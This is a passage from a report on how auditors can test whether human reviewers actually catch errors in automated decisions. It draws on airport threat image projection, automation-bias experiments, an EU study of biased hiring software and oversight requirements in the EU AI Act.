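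Officers should know that the office runs such tests, but not when or in which files. The auditors need to decide beforehand how to score responses. An officer might overturn a wrong refusal for an irrelevant reason, or ask the applicant for another payslip, and the auditors could reasonably score either as a catch or a miss. They should also include some refusals they know to be correct, because otherwise an officer who overturned every refusal would get full marks.

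### What 30 seeded cases can prove

If the auditors plant 30 errors and the officers catch 12, the catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 59%. Even at the top of that range, the officers would miss about two errors in five. The table shows how the conclusion changes with the catch rate.

| Errors caught out of 30 | Catch rate | 95% interval | What the auditors can conclude |
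|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 2% to 27% | The officers miss most errors |
| 12 | 40% | 23% to 59% | The officers miss at least two errors in five |
| 27 | 90% | 73% to 98% | The officers may still miss a quarter of errors |
| 30 | 100% | 88% to 100% | The officers may still miss more than one error in ten |

Auditors can therefore use a small test to detect very poor review, but not to confirm that review is good. They would need around 370 seeded errors to narrow the interval to about five percentage points either side of 40%. A large office could plant that many in a year across all its officers, but could hardly do so in one officer's queue.

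### Fake guns in real luggage

Airports have tested their baggage screeners in this way for more than twenty years, with a technology called threat image projection (TIP). The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether it had projected one. If it had, the screener checks the bag again without the fake item. If the screener misses the fake item, the machine displays a message about the miss (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the idea to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who discussed radar monitors and industrial inspectors in 1964.

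Maguire and Dunn drew up an early American plan to test threat image projection (TIP) on screeners who were reviewing a computer's decisions, which X-ray screeners don't usually do. The screeners' machine detected explosives automatically, and they had to decide which of the bags that set off its alarm were dangerous.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw between 2015 and 2019. They wanted to know how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. Their measure was reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. On average, 125 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability:

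k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore takes nearly four times as many cases, and the airport would have needed about 481 images per screener. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. The EU nevertheless requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff based on their scores.

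The researchers also compared these scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a typical chance of detection from 79% to about 85%. Scores on the projected images are therefore related to real detection, though loosely. But screeners did better on the projected images than in the covert tests, and Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that someone who catches 90% of projected items would catch 90% of real threats. The housing office should be equally cautious about its catch rate, which would be more reliable for comparing officers, or one year with the next, than for estimating what share of real errors officers catch.

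Comparisons over time can also mislead. The airport's average score rose during the four years, but the data could not show whether screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, so an image could stay in use for a long time.

Planting errors can also inflate reviewers' scores by making errors more common. Buser and colleagues cite several laboratory studies in which people were less likely to spot a target when targets were rare. Real bombs almost never turn up in luggage, so TIP shows screeners threats more often, partly to keep them alert. That may be good for security, but it makes the score less representative. Suppose the housing software wrongly refuses one applicant in 200, and the auditors plant an error in one file in 20. Officers would see errors about eleven times as often as usual, and would probably catch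 a larger share of them than in an ordinary month.

Auditors could plant errors in only 1% of files if there are enough files. An officer who checks 60 refusals a day would see about 130 planted errors in a year, roughly the number the airport needed for a first indication. An officer who decides five complicated cases a day would see 11, so the office could draw conclusions only about the whole team.

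### Why people follow wrong advice

In an experiment, researchers can plant far more errors than an office could, and they can compare people who have software with people who don't. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students operated a simple flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that told them when to act. These students knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that their other instruments were always right.

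Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. But the aid did not report six of the events, and students who had it missed 2.4 of those on average, compared with 0.2 for the others. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed 3.9 of these on average, so they caught about 35% of them, and almost a quarter of the students followed all six.

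The same pattern could confuse the housing office's managers, because total accuracy might rise after they introduce software even if officers become much worse at noticing the cases it gets wrong. Too much trust in the machine can't alone explain why the students followed its mistakes. They estimated that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They may have followed the mistakes because checking took attention that they needed for steering.

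Incorrect AI suggestions can mislead professionals too. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both experienced and inexperienced radiologists.

### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment on discrimination, which is harder to seed. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make twelve choices, each between two applicants (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock, or decided how much of a profit to share with a lender. The professionals' pay depended on how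 well one of their chosen applicants had done.

| Group | Professionals | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 460 | None |
| "Fair" software | 474 | Ignored gender and nationality |
| "Generic" software | 477 | Strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans |

The researchers told the professionals which kind of software they had, and warned the third group, which had the generic software, that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. That group still followed its software as readily as the second group followed the fair software. Without software, the professionals had favoured women. The fair software removed that bias, and the generic software turned it into a bias against women. Bias by nationality persisted even with the fair software.

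Even when the software graded one applicant two points higher than the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. A regulator who saw reviewers go against the software in 45% of such cases would be unlikely to suspect them of rubber-stamping its grades, yet the software still changed who got chosen. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the professionals tended to distrust the software more than defer to it, and that they often overrode it to suit their own preferences. Most of them would have earned more money by following it.

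The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for reviewers who get only a warning. No group received training or clear rules on when to override, which participants asked for in follow-up interviews, so the experiment can't show whether these would have helped. Choosing people for their speed at sums also differs from real hiring. The interviews, with 13 volunteers, suggest that discrimination might be worse in real workplaces, because participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

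### Does being held to account help?

Housing officers may check files more carefully if the housing office tells them they will have to answer for their mistakes, but the evidence is mixed. Wilkins, in a university thesis, cites a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as showing that accountability can improve performance, but notes that little research has looked at accountability in work with machines. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. A later analysis of the same data did find a difference for pilots who said they felt accountable, but careful people may be more likely to feel that way, and a manager can't make people feel accountable just by telling them they are.

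*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports that pressure can make people who get AI advice as a second opinion better or worse at telling good advice from bad, depending on the conditions. An officer who fears blame might read more closely or simply agree with the computer.

The evidence for making disagreement easy is somewhat better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. This bears on the Home Office's rule that caseworkers must explain why they reject IPIC's recommendations but not why they accept them. The size of the effect may differ for caseworkers, because deciding a migrant's case is much more serious than labelling data. To measure it, the Home Office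 could drop the rule for half its caseworkers for a few months and compare the two groups' catch rates on seeded cases.

### Checklists, standards and the law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, but it sets no test of whether they do. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of testing this. One is a checklist, which an auditor would use to check whether overseers have been trained and warned about trusting the system too much, and whether there is a stop button. This is quick, but an organisation could pass without its overseers ever catching an error. The list also has no natural end, since an auditor could always add another item about skills, shift lengths or job design.

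In an empirical test, overseers would work with the system for a set period while researchers recorded which errors the overseers noticed and whether they corrected them properly. This measures what the law is meant to achieve. But the test has to be run by people who know how to do psychological experiments, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test as the software and staff change.

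Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for instance by running a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a review that exists in name only can still have excellent paperwork, so it would be better to start with a small seeded test. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, 30 seeded files use ten hours of officers' time, plus the work of preparing them. Part of the expense that worries Langer and colleagues comes from controlled experiments comparing different screens or explanations, which an auditor can skip if they only want to know whether one team catches errors.

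Official standards could settle what counts as enough. When Langer and colleagues were writing in 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still developing a Trustworthiness Framework, and the international bodies ISO and IEC had only a committee draft on human oversight (42105). Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and small firms in particular would struggle to know whether they were within the law. The Act's main high-risk duties have been delayed until December 2027, which leaves some time to write an empirical test into a standard.

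Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, such as by face. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Inserting known false matches would show how many more errors the second person catches. If each person catches 40% of false matches and their misses are independent, together they catch 64%. If they tend to miss the same ones, the pair will do little better than one person.

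Canada's directive, the DSA and the American rule on prior authorisation don't require seeded tests of reviewers either. The Dutch data protection authority, the ICO and the EDPS suggest such tests but don't require them, and none of the three obliges anyone to publish a catch rate. An employer or agency that runs the tests can therefore withhold a bad result. Published practice is lacking, so the EDPS's 2025 paper takes its example of such a test from airport baggage screening rather than from a bank or a welfare office.

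### Fairness to reviewers

Reviewers may resent seeded cases as a trap, but managers don't have to keep a test secret for it to be useful. The airport's screeners knew that TIP monitored them, but not which images were fake. How managers use the scores matters more. Suppose the housing office gives each officer ten seeded errors and disciplines anyone who catches fewer than five. An officer who normally catches 60% would fail about one time in six, and one who normally catches 40% would pass more than one time in three. Until an officer has seen a few hundred cases, the office should report results only for the team and use individual scores only for training, if at all.

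Reviewers may also score low because they have too little time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to check AI's marking of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others concentrated on borderline results or on the kinds of answer the AI seemed likely to misjudge. This is a sensible use of limited time, but a reviewer who worked this way would miss an error an auditor had planted in an easy case. Auditors should therefore ask reviewers how they choose what to read before blaming them for missing errors.

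Staff may also spot the fakes. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of projected images to look unrealistic. Airports can avoid this with covert tests. Similarly, the housing office could have an auditor apply in the ordinary way, with documents that the software is known to misread. The software may not make the mistake every time, so this takes more attempts than planting an error directly.

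### Cases with no agreed answer

Some decisions have no single right answer, so testers cannot plant a clear error for reviewers to catch. Two careful, experienced officers may disagree about whether an applicant had good enough reasons for leaving her last flat. Langer and colleagues make a similar point about fairness, arguing that no system can satisfy all of its several definitions at once.

Auditors can still seed factual errors into cases that have no agreed right answer. If the software has overlooked a letter from the applicant's doctor, an officer who reads the file should notice, whatever the officer then decides. Auditors can also test for consistency by giving different officers two versions of a file that differ only in the applicant's sex or nationality. No single decision would prove anything, but if officers upheld 60% of refusals for Italians and 45% for Germans across a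 few hundred matched files, the auditors would know that something was wrong without having to agree on the right answer for each file.
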